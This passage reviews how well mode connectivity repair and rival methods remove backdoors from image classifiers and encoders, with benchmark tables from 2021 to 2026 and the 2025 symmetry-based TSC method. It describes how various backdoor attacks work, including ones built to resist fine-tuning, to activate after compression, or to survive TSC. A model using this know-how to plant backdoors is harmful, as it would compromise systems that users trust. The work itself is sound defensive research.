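The first two terms are the straight line between the endpoints, and the last is a correction learned from the repair data. Near an endpoint, the straight line alone still gives a good network that learned from the full training set, and the correction is small. In the middle, the straight line gives a useless network, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the correction.

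The control point θ has as many weights as the whole network. With only 50 repair images, many values of θ would classify those images correctly all along the curve, but most of them would do badly on new images. Each additional image rules out some of these poor solutions. Additional images matter most where the curve needs the largest correction, which is why scarce data lowered the ResNet's clean accuracy far more at t = 0.6 than at t = 0.2.

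θ makes up 32% of the mixture at t = 0.2 and 48% at t = 0.6, but the endpoints' shares change more. At t = 0.2 the first endpoint contributes 64% and the second 4%, so most of the first network's structure is intact. At t = 0.6 they contribute 16% and 36%, and θ has to compensate for the mismatch between the two networks' neurons. A θ trained on 50 images does this poorly for clean inputs, but it disrupts the trigger about as well as one trained on 2,500.

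## Later comparisons with fine-tuning and pruning (2021 to 2026)

From 2021 on, researchers who proposed a new repair often compared it with MCR. Most later evidence about MCR therefore comes from people developing a competing repair or an attack meant to survive repairs. In the early comparisons, MCR did better than fine-tuning against some attacks and worse against others. In a much larger 2025 comparison, it left most backdoors almost intact.

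The first bad result for mode connectivity repair (MCR) came within months of the original paper, in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020). This attack uses a second network to generate a different trigger for every image. On CIFAR-10, networks along the MCR curve gave triggered images the attacker's label about as reliably as they gave clean images the right one, so the backdoor remained. Fine-pruning also failed. Clean accuracy was never much higher than the attack success rate, no matter how many neurons the defender pruned.

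### Neural Attention Distillation (2021)

In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) compared mode connectivity repair with fine-tuning, fine-pruning and their own method, NAD. NAD first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network to serve as a teacher. It then fine-tunes the original network with an added penalty for differences between the image regions that activate its layers and those that activate the teacher's.

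All four methods had the same 5% of the clean training images, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. The network was a small Wide ResNet with a clean accuracy between 81% and 86% before repair. Three of the attacks have not come up so far:

- Trojan: the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons.
- SIG: a faint wave pattern covers training images that really belong to the target class, so their labels are right.
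- Refool: the trigger looks like a reflection in a window. The test used GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, while the other attacks used CIFAR-10.

For MCR, Li, Lyu and colleagues kept the network at t = 0.3. The table gives the ASR after each repair, in percent.

| Attack | Fine-tuning | FP | MCR | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.2 | 99.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Trojan | 71.8 | 41.0 | 41.3 | 19.6 |
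| Blended | 36.6 | 93.6 | 64.3 | 4.0 |
| Label-consistent | 75.1 | 29.9 | 33.0 | 9.2 |
| SIG | 9.2 | 74.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Refool | 14.4 | 63.5 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| Average | 37.4 | 67.0 | 25.6 | 7.2 |

MCR beat fine-tuning against five of the six attacks and had the second-lowest average ASR, after NAD. Its average clean accuracy was 79.8%, about one point below the other three. These results are fairly good, but MCR's ASR was still 33% or more against three attacks, far above the roughly 1% that Zhao and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 with the same number of images.

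Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect that triggers made of complicated noise hinder the training of the curve. The curve is trained only on clean images, so the trigger can affect it only through the way the backdoored network has learned to detect the trigger. For example, a Blended trigger covers the whole image, so the network may detect it partly with neurons that it also uses for ordinary objects, and training on clean images would tend to preserve those neurons.

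The choice of endpoints may matter more. By default, Li, Lyu and colleagues used the same backdoored model at both ends, and they report that a fine-tuned model at one end did not help. If both endpoints have weights w, the Bézier formula reduces to

φ(t) = (1 − 2t(1 − t))w + 2t(1 − t)θ

At t = 0.3, the point on the curve is 58% the attacker's model, w, and 42% θ. The curve is a straight line that runs from w part of the way to θ and back. If θ starts at the average of the endpoints, it starts at w, and every network on the line is initially the backdoored model. This setup differs from both the two-model and one-model versions that Zhao and colleagues proposed.

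The setup probably also explains FP's poor result. Li, Lyu and colleagues point out that the last convolutional layer of this small network has few neurons, so the backdoor and the ordinary task probably share many of them. Pruning then reaches the accuracy limit before it removes the backdoor.

More clean data helped MCR a great deal. With 20% of the training set, or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, MCR and NAD both stopped nearly all six attacks, while the ASR after fine-tuning was still about 10 points higher. FP hardly improved. But few defenders who download a model will have 10,000 clean images, and those who do could also consider training a new model.

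### Adversarial Neuron Pruning (2021)

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, used a smaller set of 500 clean images. Their method, ANP, looks for neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights and biases. It scales these up or down by a small fraction, choosing the changes that most increase the loss on clean images. A backdoored network fails sooner under these changes than a clean one. It also tends to predict the attacker's label even without the trigger, which suggests that the changes activate the backdoor's neurons.

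To find these neurons, ANP gives each one a mask value m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and then trains only the masks. It minimises

α · L(m) + (1 − α) · max L(m + δ)

where L is the loss on clean images and δ stands for the worst small changes to the neurons. The first term keeps clean accuracy high, and the second term favours masks that leave the network hard to provoke. ANP then removes every neuron whose mask has fallen below a threshold, with no fine-tuning afterwards. A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so a few hundred images can be enough to choose the masks.

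Wu and Wang tested six attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10: BadNets, Blended, label-consistent, SIG and two forms of the input-aware attack. They ran each experiment five times. The table shows their results in percent, averaged over the six attacks.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 97.6 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 90.5 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 87.0 | 3.0 |
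| FP | 92.0 | 21.3 |
| MCR, t = 0.3 | 86.3 | 16.3 |
| ANP | 92.5 | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning at the higher rate did better than MCR on both measures. It lost 7.0 points of accuracy and left an ASR of 3%, while MCR lost 7.7 points and left an ASR of 16%. A defender can't see the ASR, but anyone willing to accept MCR's loss of accuracy would also have accepted the smaller loss from fine-tuning. This is close to the comparison that was missing in 2020, in which both methods are allowed to lose the same amount of accuracy.

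The input-aware attack accounts for most of the gap. MCR left an ASR of 30% when all triggered images had the same target label and 35% when the target depended on the class. Fine-tuning left less than 2% in both cases at either learning rate. Against BadNets, MCR left 5.7%, between the two fine-tuning results.

Wu and Wang tried two learning rates for fine-tuning but only one position on the curve. A network nearer the backdoored endpoint might have kept more clean accuracy, but it is unlikely to have had a lower ASR, because moving towards that endpoint generally makes the trigger effective again.

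### MCR in BackdoorBench

The 2022 BackdoorBench paper covers nine defences but not MCR, which the developers added later. BackdoorBench's *defense.mcr* documentation page describes a program that fine-tunes a copy of a poisoned model, then trains a curve between the two models using part of the data. It then measures clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy at a chosen position on the curve.

The suite tests the one-model version by default. This suits a benchmark in which every defence starts from a single backdoored model, since the two-model version would need a second backdoored model for each attack, dataset and architecture. But Zhao and colleagues got nearly all their evidence from the two-model version.

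Users can change most of the relevant choices:

- the type of curve, how many bends it has and for how many epochs it trains
- for how many epochs the second endpoint is fine-tuned
- the position t of the network to test
- how much clean accuracy the defender will tolerate losing
- another model to load as the second endpoint, which allows the two-model version

Another setting controls whether the curve training and the batch-normalisation update use the poisoned dataset or a clean subset. Only the clean subset matches the use of MCR as a repair. A network that stopped responding to the trigger would have a higher loss on poisoned data, so training on that data would keep the backdoor.

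Papers outside the suite also used the name MCR for different setups. *DECK* (2022), which proposes a way to harden models against backdoors, connected the poisoned model to its fine-tuned version. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024) still used MCR as a baseline and trained it for 100 epochs with the published code. Two papers' MCR scores may come from different procedures, so readers need to check which endpoints each paper used before comparing the scores.

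### The 2025 comparison

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the most extensive results in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, where they tested MCR and six other repairs alongside their own. They built their code mainly on BackdoorBench and describe MCR as a curve from the backdoored model to a slightly fine-tuned copy. They gave each defence 5% of the clean training set. On CIFAR-10 this is 2,500 images, the same as the largest budget in the original 2020 MCR paper.

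Another repair, FT-SAM (2023), fine-tunes the network with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the clean loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This leads to weights whose loss stays low under small changes. SAM could help against backdoors because ordinary fine-tuning has little to correct in a network that already classifies the clean images correctly, while the shifted network makes more mistakes and so produces larger gradients. ANP and FT-SAM both look for the worst small change to the network, but ANP removes the neurons involved and FT-SAM retrains them.

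The attacks include several that are newer than MCR:

- WaNet bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern.
- SBL takes a network with a BadNets or Blended backdoor and trains it further so that the backdoor resists fine-tuning.
- SAPA designs the poisoned images so that small changes to the trained weights barely raise the loss on them.
- Narcissus optimises its trigger on a substitute model and leaves all labels correct.

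The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10, in percent, for a PreAct-ResNet18 trained with 5% poisoned images. The averages over the twelve attacks are calculated from the published figures.

| Attack | No repair | MCR | FP | ANP | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.7 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Blended | 99.6 | 99.0 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 29.6 |
| SSBA | 94.9 | 92.1 | 16.3 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| LF | 98.0 | 97.3 | 59.1 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
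| Input-aware | 90.2 | 95.5 | 35.2 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| WaNet | 85.5 | 20.8 | 7.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Label-consistent | 98.3 | 99.9 | 73.0 | 13.8 | 57.2 |
| SIG | 95.1 | 95.8 | 43.0 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| SBL-BadNets | 93.5 | 91.8 | 1.1 | 51.6 | 60.0 |
| SBL-Blended | 97.7 | 99.6 | 79.7 | 20.5 | 77.9 |
| SAPA | 100 | 100 | 41.9 | 1.1 | 8.4 |
| Narcissus | 90.9 | 86.6 | 68.6 | 49.3 | 27.9 |
| Average ASR | 94.4 | 82.2 | 39.7 | 13.6 | 23.3 |
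| Average clean accuracy | 92.7 | 93.0 | 92.7 | 86.7 | 92.8 |

Peng and colleagues count a repair as successful if it brings the ASR below 15%. MCR succeeds against one of twelve attacks, FP against three, FT-SAM against seven and ANP against eight. MCR's average clean accuracy is 93.0%, slightly above that of the unrepaired networks. In 2020, by contrast, the ResNet's clean accuracy had fallen to 80.5% at t = 0.4. The networks along the 2025 curves seem to have behaved much like the original, on triggered images as well as clean ones.

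Zhao and colleagues' rule, which relies on a fixed drop in clean accuracy, would have been hard to apply to such a curve, because accuracy at t = 0.4 had barely changed. A defender could take this as a warning that the curve has not reached a usefully repaired model. High clean accuracy alone does not show this, however, because FT-SAM preserves just as much accuracy and removes many more backdoors.

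ANP achieved a low ASR but lost about 6 points of clean accuracy. In Wu and Wang's own tests, it lost only 1.5 points with a fifth as many images. The tests used different networks, attacks and settings, and developers usually know better than others how to set up their own method. MCR could also have done worse in later comparisons because others chose its settings.

This comparison has no separate row for plain fine-tuning, but for FP, Peng and colleagues set the pruning rate to 1% and then fine-tuned for 100 epochs. If 1% is the total share of neurons removed, their FP is close to plain fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on the same 2,500 images appears to do considerably better than MCR.

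Single cells in these tables can be misleading. Against SBL-BadNets, FP left an ASR of 32% at 1% poisoning, 1.1% at 5% and 91% at 10%. Peng and colleagues give one figure per cell without a measure of spread, so some of this variation may be chance. MCR's failures are too many and too large to be explained by chance.

### Larger images and traffic signs

MCR did even worse on ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, using a ResNet50. With 0.5% of the training images poisoned, MCR lowered the ASR of BadNets only from 99.8% to 99.7%, while FP lowered it to 9.8% and FT-SAM to 9.5%. ANP, which was very effective on CIFAR-10, lowered it only to 94.2%. All four methods failed against Blended at the same poisoning rate, with an ASR of 63% after FP, 75% after FT-SAM, 93% after ANP and 95% after MCR.

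On ImageNet, the defender's 5% contains more images than on CIFAR-10 but fewer per class. Most ImageNet classes have roughly 1,300 training images, so 5% is about 65 per class, compared with 250 on CIFAR-10. In 2020, however, MCR removed the backdoor from a CIFAR-10 network using five images per class, so a shortage of images is probably not the main reason.

On GTSRB, MCR looks no worse than FP. At 5% poisoning, MCR left attack success rates of 4.0% for BadNets and 5.8% for WaNet, while FP left 2.1% and 12.2%. Both left about 99% or more for Blended and SSBA. Better forms of fine-tuning have largely overcome this weakness. FT-SAM, for example, left 25% for Blended and 4.9% for SSBA.

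Peng and colleagues also applied the repairs to networks without a backdoor, which is what most cautious users would have. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0% with MCR, 91.3% with FT-SAM, 92.1% with FP and 83.1% with ANP. MCR lost more accuracy on this clean network than on most of the backdoored ones.

### Cases in which the ASR rose

Mode connectivity repair did not reduce the success rate of five of the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks at 5% poisoning. SAPA stayed at 100%, and the other four rose, including the input-aware attack, which went from 90.2% to 95.5%. At 1% poisoning, the label-consistent attack rose from 75.9% to 82.5%. The largest increase was on ImageNet100, where the same attack at 1% poisoning rose from 33.0% to 76.8%. Fine-pruning reduced it to 4.3%, so clean training alone did not cause the increase.

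Peng and colleagues don't explain these increases. Batch normalisation may contribute, though this is only a guess, because statistics computed from clean images can amplify a neuron's response to the trigger. In the earlier example, the response rose from 2.8 to 10 when 10% of the training images were poisoned. The same calculation with 1% poisoned gives a rise from about 7 to 10.

The increase is a practical problem because the defender sees no sign of it. In the ImageNet100 case, clean accuracy rose from 84.1% to 85.5%, which would look like an improvement.

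### When the one-model version still worked

Many of MCR's successes in the 2025 tables involve networks that still made avoidable mistakes on clean images. The clearest examples are VGG19 with batch normalisation and Inception-v3, two other architectures that Peng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. The table gives clean accuracy before the repair and ASR after MCR, in percent.

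| Attack | VGG19: accuracy before | VGG19: ASR after | Inception-v3: accuracy before | Inception-v3: ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 87.4 | 2.5 | 89.3 | 5.4 |
| Input-aware | 89.2 | 5.4 | 89.0 | 1.4 |
| LF | 89.3 | 1.0 | 91.4 | 22.2 |
| BadNets | 91.2 | 55.2 | 90.2 | 70.2 |
| SSBA | 91.5 | 81.8 | 90.5 | 62.7 |
| Label-consistent | 91.8 | 100 | 92.2 | 96.6 |
| SIG | 91.9 | 99.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
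| Blended | 92.2 | 96.6 | 90.2 | 91.6 |

For both architectures, MCR succeeded only where the starting accuracy was lowest. When a network can still learn from clean images, the gradients in fine-tuning and curve training are larger, so both methods change its weights more.

The two clean-label attacks show the same pattern more strongly. On the PreAct-ResNet18, MCR left an ASR of 95.8% for SIG at 5% poisoning but only 1.3% at 10%. For the label-consistent attack, the figures are 99.9% and 12.8%. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so a clean-label attacker who poisons 10% of the training set puts the trigger on every image of the target class. The training set then has no trigger-free images of that class, and the network's clean accuracy is only about 84.5%. MCR trains the network to recognise such images using clean repair data, which raises its accuracy to 90% and mostly removes the backdoor.

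This pattern has exceptions. The networks with SBL backdoors also started with a low clean accuracy, around 91%, but kept their backdoors, although SBL attackers train specifically to resist fine-tuning. The input-aware backdoor survived in a PreAct-ResNet18 that started at 91.5%. The attack itself also affects the starting accuracy, so the tables can't separate the effects of the two. Still, the pattern suggests that one-model MCR, like fine-tuning, depends on having some error on clean images to correct.

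### What changed between 2020 and 2025

Part of the difference comes from the attacks used. Against BadNets, whose trigger resembles the white square of the 2020 experiments, MCR also did fairly well in 2021, with an ASR of about 5% in both comparisons. Most of its worst results were against triggers that cover the whole image or differ from one image to the next. Attackers also now poison a smaller share of images than the 10% that was usual in 2020. When Peng and colleagues lowered the share from 10% to 5% and then 1%, the ASR for BadNets after MCR rose from 2.0% to 7.6% and then 18.1%.

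New attacks can't fully explain MCR's worse results, because it also did worse against the old attack. The closest comparison is between two VGG experiments that both used CIFAR-10, 2,500 clean images and a white square near the bottom right corner. MCR left an ASR of 1.1% in the 2020 experiment and 55.2% in the 2025 one. The 2025 VGG was deeper and used batch normalisation, and half as many training images were poisoned. Another large change was the use of a fine-tuned copy as the second endpoint instead of a separately trained model. The lower poisoning rate is unlikely to have caused the 54-point rise, since it raised the ASR by only about 6 points in the PreAct-ResNet18. The change of endpoint is a more likely cause, but nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 tests with a second, separately trained model.

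*Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022) tested mode connectivity repair on networks that follow an object through a video and lose it when the trigger appears. The second endpoint was another backdoored tracker trained from a different random start, as in the two-model version. When the defender had no clean data, precision, the share of frames in which the tracker's position is close to the true one, was 84.0% on clean videos and 25.5% on triggered ones. Precision on triggered videos was 17.3% with 5% clean data and 22.1% with 10%. A successful repair would have raised it to near 84%. The task is far from image classification, and the paper used only the tracker at t = 0.5, but the method still clearly failed with the kind of endpoints that worked in 2020.

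The choice of t is a weaker explanation. The later tests used 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, all well inside the range in which the 2020 curves had a low ASR. In the one-model version, though, the two halves of the curve are not equivalent. At t = 0.4, the backdoored original makes up 36% of the mixture and the fine-tuned copy 16%. If fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor, a position nearer t = 1 could be safer, but it would make the curve pointless. It also would not have helped MCR against SSBA, because Peng and colleagues found that the loss on images with that attack's trigger stayed low along the curve.

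Peng and colleagues may not have tested MCR fairly. They trained its curve for 200 epochs, twice as many as Zhao and colleagues, with an initial learning rate of 0.02, the highest of the three used in the 2020 repeated runs. They set t to 0.4 to match their own method, but they had chosen that value by trying others on many of the same attacks, and they did no such search for MCR. They also describe the second endpoint as only "slightly" fine-tuned, and longer or faster fine-tuning might have removed more of the backdoor before curve training began.

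None of these choices looks designed to make MCR fail, and FP and FT-SAM also compete with the new method. Both did much better than MCR on CIFAR-10 with the same images and, as far as the paper shows, no more tuning. MCR's ASR figures could well improve with other settings, but a different t or learning rate seems unlikely to make the one-model version outperform FT-SAM.

### Attacks and evaluations in 2026

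It is unclear how many evaluations since late 2025 still include MCR. The attacks they test now differ more from those of 2020. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), for example, tests nine traditional attacks and three conditional ones, in which the backdoor becomes active only after someone compresses the model. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits, activates two of the conditional backdoors, and pruning activates the third.

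A conditional backdoor would undermine the usual way of scoring mode connectivity repair. The attack success rate could be near zero both before and after the repair, even though the backdoor was still intact. To check whether the repair had removed it, a tester would have to compress the repaired network and then test it on images stamped with the trigger. The pruning-conditioned attack is a particular problem for fine-pruning, because the pruning step might activate the backdoor.

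## Endpoints in one basin: why the one-model version fails, and the 2025 remedy

One-model MCR left most backdoors intact in the 2025 comparison. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* attributes this to the second endpoint, a lightly fine-tuned copy that stays in the same loss basin as the backdoored original. The curve between them can therefore be short and nearly straight, and the backdoor works all along it. Peng and colleagues instead use a copy of the original with its neurons in a different order, which gives exactly the same outputs but lies much farther away in weight space.

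### A second endpoint close to the first

In the two-weight example, the curve that disabled the backdoor ran between (−1, 0) and (1, 0), opposite points on the circle of zero clean loss. Suppose instead that the defender has only the first network and fine-tunes a copy, which moves a short way round the circle to (−0.98, 0.2). The clean loss at the midpoint of the line between these two endpoints is only about 0.0001, so training hardly bends the path. The triggered-input loss is y², and y rises only from 0 to 0.2 along the path, so this loss never exceeds 0.04. At t = 0.4 it is about 0.006, compared with 0.92 at the same position on the curve between opposite points.

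The defender minimises the same clean loss in both cases. The backdoor fails on the long curve because keeping the clean loss low there requires a large detour, which the short curve does not need.

The evidence from a real network is the MCR curve for SSBA, along which the loss on triggered images stayed low. Peng and colleagues map the loss around an MCR curve only for this attack, and they don't report the clean loss on the straight line between the endpoints, which would show directly whether the endpoints share a basin. They probably do, since Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between fine-tuned copies of the same network.

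Min and colleagues seem to disagree, concluding that backdoored and repaired networks lie in separate basins. But they measured errors on triggered images, and their repaired networks had already lost most of the backdoor's effect. Two networks can share a basin for clean images and still be separated on triggered ones. This difference may also explain why one-model MCR sometimes works, for instance against BadNets at 10% poisoning. If fine-tuning moves the copy far enough to weaken the trigger, part of the curve will be safe even though the clean loss is low everywhere between the endpoints.

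### Reordering neurons without changing the outputs

If we swap two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. This property is called permutation invariance.

Suppose a small network has two hidden neurons and calculates a score for the label "truck". The first neuron outputs 1 when the image contains the shape of a truck, and the second outputs 1 when the image contains the trigger. The network multiplies the first output by 1 and the second by 5, then adds them. The table compares this network with a copy whose neurons are swapped, and with the average of the two.

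| Network | Neuron 1 detects | Neuron 2 detects | Outgoing weights | Score for a truck | Score for the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | truck | trigger | 1 and 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Reordered copy | trigger | truck | 5 and 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | half of each | half of each | 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both endpoints have the full backdoor, but their average can't distinguish a truck from the trigger. Training on clean images would bring the score for a truck back to 1. If it did this by lowering both outgoing weights to 1, the trigger's score would also fall to 1. It could instead reduce only the neurons' response to trucks, leaving the trigger's score at 3. The backdoor is weaker than before in either case, but clean training doesn't determine by how much.

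In a larger network, each layer l has a matrix of weights W_l, and reordering changes it to

P_l · W_l · P_{l−1}ᵀ

Here P_l is a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. It reorders the neurons of layer l, and P_{l−1}ᵀ reorders the incoming weights to match the new order of layer l−1. A layer with 64 neurons can be ordered in more than 10⁸⁹ ways, so every trained network has a vast number of equivalent copies.

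Researchers usually reorder neurons to bring networks together. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) describes the conjecture behind this work, that a suitable reordering places independently trained networks in one connected basin. Peng and colleagues instead use reordering to move two identical networks apart, which gives a defender with one model something like the two-model setting of 2020, where both endpoints contain the same backdoor but their neurons don't match. In the two-weight example, changing the sign of x leaves both losses the same, so the defender could turn (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and train the long curve.

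### Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity

Peng and colleagues call their method Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC). One round goes as follows:

1. Copy the current model and reorder the copy's neurons so that they match the original's as badly as possible.
2. Train a Bézier curve between the original and this copy on the clean repair data for 200 epochs.
3. Take the network at t = 0.4.
4. Reorder its neurons so that they match the original's as well as possible.
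5. Train a second curve from the original to this realigned network, again for 200 epochs.
6. Take the network at t = 0.4 on the second curve and fine-tune it for five epochs at a very low learning rate.

The defender then starts the next round with the resulting network. For ordinary classifiers, the default is three rounds.

The first curve damages the backdoor but also lowers clean accuracy, because it joins networks whose neurons don't match. The second curve is meant to restore clean accuracy. It resembles one-model MCR, except that its far endpoint comes from the damaged part of the first curve instead of light fine-tuning.

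In step 1, the defender chooses the new order of each layer by solving

P′_l = arg max over P of Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − P·xᵢ‖²

where xᵢ lists the outputs of the layer's neurons for clean image i. Suppose a layer has two neurons, which output 3 and 1 for the only image. Leaving them in place gives a distance of 0, while swapping them gives (3 − 1)² + (1 − 3)² = 8, so the defender swaps them. Step 4 compares the outputs of two different networks and minimises the distance instead. In practice, Peng and colleagues use correlations between neurons and find the best matching with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning items one to one. This requires no labels.

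At t = 0.4, 36% of the mixture still comes from the original model, and a single round wasn't enough to remove the backdoor in the SSBA example. After three rounds, the original model's direct share falls to 0.36³, or about 5%. The backdoor could also persist through the control points, which start at the average of their endpoints.

TSC's three rounds, with two curves each, take 1,200 epochs of curve training, compared with 200 for MCR. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, this means processing 3 million images, compared with 5 million in the original training. The defender still needs only a small set of clean images, but the repair now takes roughly three fifths as much work as training the original model.

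The extra training also makes it harder to tell why TSC works better than MCR, because Peng and colleagues gave MCR only one curve. Repeating MCR six times, starting each time from the previous result, would have shown how much the extra training helps by itself. Reordering does seem to matter, since with 200 epochs of training for each curve, the ASR fell faster along TSC's first curve than along the MCR curve, although clean accuracy also fell faster.

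### A theorem about upper bounds

Peng and colleagues support the method with a theorem about three trained networks, A, B and C. It compares the curve from A to B with the curve from A to C on a dataset D. For each layer l, M_l(A, B; D) measures how far apart the outputs of A's and B's neurons are on that dataset. If

M_l(A, B; D) ≤ M_l(A, C; D) for every layer l

then the average losses along the two curves have upper bounds U_AB and U_AC, with U_AB ≤ U_AC. The theorem assumes that the loss and the neurons' responses can't change arbitrarily fast, that corresponding layers of B and C have weights of equal overall size, and that both curves bend by equal amounts. A corollary applies this to reordering. The best-matching order has the lowest bound, the existing order comes next, and the worst-matching order has the highest.

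The theorem orders upper bounds on the losses, not the losses themselves. If one loss is at most 5 and another is at most 8, the second could still be smaller. Any upper bound is compatible with a backdoor that works perfectly along the whole curve, with a loss near zero on triggered images. Taken literally, the theorem is nearly trivial, because bounds in the required order exist for any two finite losses. Its content comes from the particular bounds that the proof constructs. These grow with the distance between the neurons' outputs, but they also multiply the sizes of the weights from layer to layer, so for a deep network they are probably far above the actual losses.

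The theorem also holds for any dataset, including clean images, so it gives no reason to expect that reordering will harm the backdoor more than the ordinary task. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound for clean images also gets looser, which is why they add the second curve. The difference between clean and triggered images has to come from training on clean images alone, which the theorem doesn't model.

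The datasets also differ, because the defender chooses the order of the neurons using clean images, while the relevant claim is about triggered ones. This doesn't matter for an exact copy, because its distance from the original is zero on every dataset and no reordering can reduce it. It could matter for the fine-tuned copy that MCR uses. That copy probably responds to triggered images much as the original does, so the theorem's condition plausibly holds, but isn't guaranteed to.

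Clean data may provide the least information about the neurons most important to the backdoor. If a trigger neuron outputs zero on every clean image, it has no correlation with any other neuron, so the matching has no basis for moving it. Its connections would still change if neurons in neighbouring layers moved, which could be enough to disrupt the trigger.

For the second curve, Peng and colleagues compare the realigned network with a hypothetical one that is equally well aligned but still has the backdoor. They conclude that the upper bound on the triggered-image loss is higher for the realigned network, which again doesn't show that the loss itself is higher. The proof also covers only plain layered networks, whereas most of the experiments used networks with batch normalisation and shortcut connections. The case for TSC therefore depends on the experiments.

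### Results on image classifiers

In the main supervised tests on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet100, the ASR after TSC was below 15%, the paper's threshold for success, in all 86 combinations of attack, poisoning rate and dataset. In five of these, it was already below 15% before the repair. TSC also succeeded against all eight attacks on each of the two other architectures, VGG19 and Inception-v3, where MCR failed against most of them.

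Its closest competitor was SAU (2023), which alters clean images slightly so that they fool the network, then trains the network to resist them. The table gives averages over the attacks, calculated from the published figures, and the highest ASR for any single attack, all as percentages.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Accuracy before repair | TSC: accuracy | TSC: average ASR | TSC: highest ASR | SAU: accuracy | SAU: average ASR | SAU: highest ASR |
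|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 92.7 | 90.2 | 4.9 | 14.5 | 91.0 | 3.0 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 92.9 | 91.0 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 89.4 | 10.1 | 36.2 |
| ImageNet100, 1% | 81.3 | 78.4 | 3.6 | 10.0 | 73.2 | 6.5 | 39.3 |

On CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, SAU did slightly better than TSC on both measures, but TSC was more reliable across the other settings. Against BadNets at 1% poisoning, for example, SAU reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 65%, and on GTSRB it sometimes left a network that classified at most about a tenth of clean images correctly. A defender can detect this loss of accuracy by testing the network on clean images. In other cases, such as Blended and SIG on CIFAR-10 at 1%, accuracy stayed high but the backdoor survived, which is harder to protect against.

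The 15% threshold is lenient, because an attacker may be satisfied with a trigger that works on one image in seven, especially if they can try several images. With a 10% threshold, TSC would have failed against Blended and Narcissus on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning.

TSC usually lost 2 to 3 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where FT-SAM and MCR lost almost none. The loss could be larger on ImageNet100, where accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% against the Blended attack at 0.5% poisoning. On networks that never had a backdoor, TSC lost 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on ImageNet100, about the same as MCR.

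Peng and colleagues also designed an attack against TSC. The attacker uses partly poisoned data to train a curve between the backdoored network and a reordered copy, and adjusts the endpoints as well, so that the backdoor works along the whole curve. After TSC, the ASR was at most 7.3% on CIFAR-10 and 9.6% on ImageNet100. Peng and colleagues suggest that training on clean images makes the defender's curve avoid the attacker's region. The defender may also reorder the neurons differently from the attacker, since many orders can satisfy the objective. These results are encouraging, but people who design a defence don't always find the best attack against it.

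All these results come from the researchers who proposed TSC. Abad and colleagues cite the work in their survey of backdoor defences, but that doesn't show whether the results hold elsewhere.

### The position on the curves and the number of rounds

TSC has two main settings, the position t and the number of rounds. Peng and colleagues varied both on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning and averaged the results over twelve attacks. Moving t towards 0.5 removed more of the backdoor and lowered clean accuracy slightly. Beyond 0.5, the effect reversed. They used the same t on both curves. Positions past the middle of the first curve approach the reordered copy, which has the full backdoor.

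Additional rounds removed more of the backdoor and made results more consistent between attacks, but they lowered accuracy. The number of rounds needed depended on how much data the attacker had poisoned. At 10% poisoning, one or two rounds were enough against BadNets, the input-aware attack and the label-consistent attack. At 1%, three rounds were needed to work against every attack.

Peng and colleagues recommend that cautious defenders use more rounds and a larger t. Doing so would lower accuracy and require more computation, and the defenders would not know whether the extra repair was necessary.

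### Encoders trained without labels

Many image systems use an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. The user adds a small classifier for each task, and Peng and colleagues mostly test encoders with such a classifier added. SimCLR trains an encoder without labels by making it produce similar numbers for two altered versions of the same picture. CLIP learns from pictures and their captions, so it can classify a picture without an added classifier by comparing the picture with captions that name the possible classes.

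An attacker can put a backdoor in the encoder itself. The BadEncoder attack makes the encoder produce features for triggered images that resemble those of the target class, so classifiers built on the encoder assign the images to that class. Many repairs need labelled images, so they can't be used when the defender has only unlabelled ones. Curve methods need only a loss to minimise, so a defender can train the curve with the encoder's own training procedure.

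The table shows results against BadEncoder with an added classifier. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in percent. STL10 contains photographs of objects, and Food101 contains photographs of food.

| Encoder | Task | Before repair | MCR | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | STL10 | 76.7 / 99.7 | 74.9 / 7.9 | 71.1 / 4.4 |
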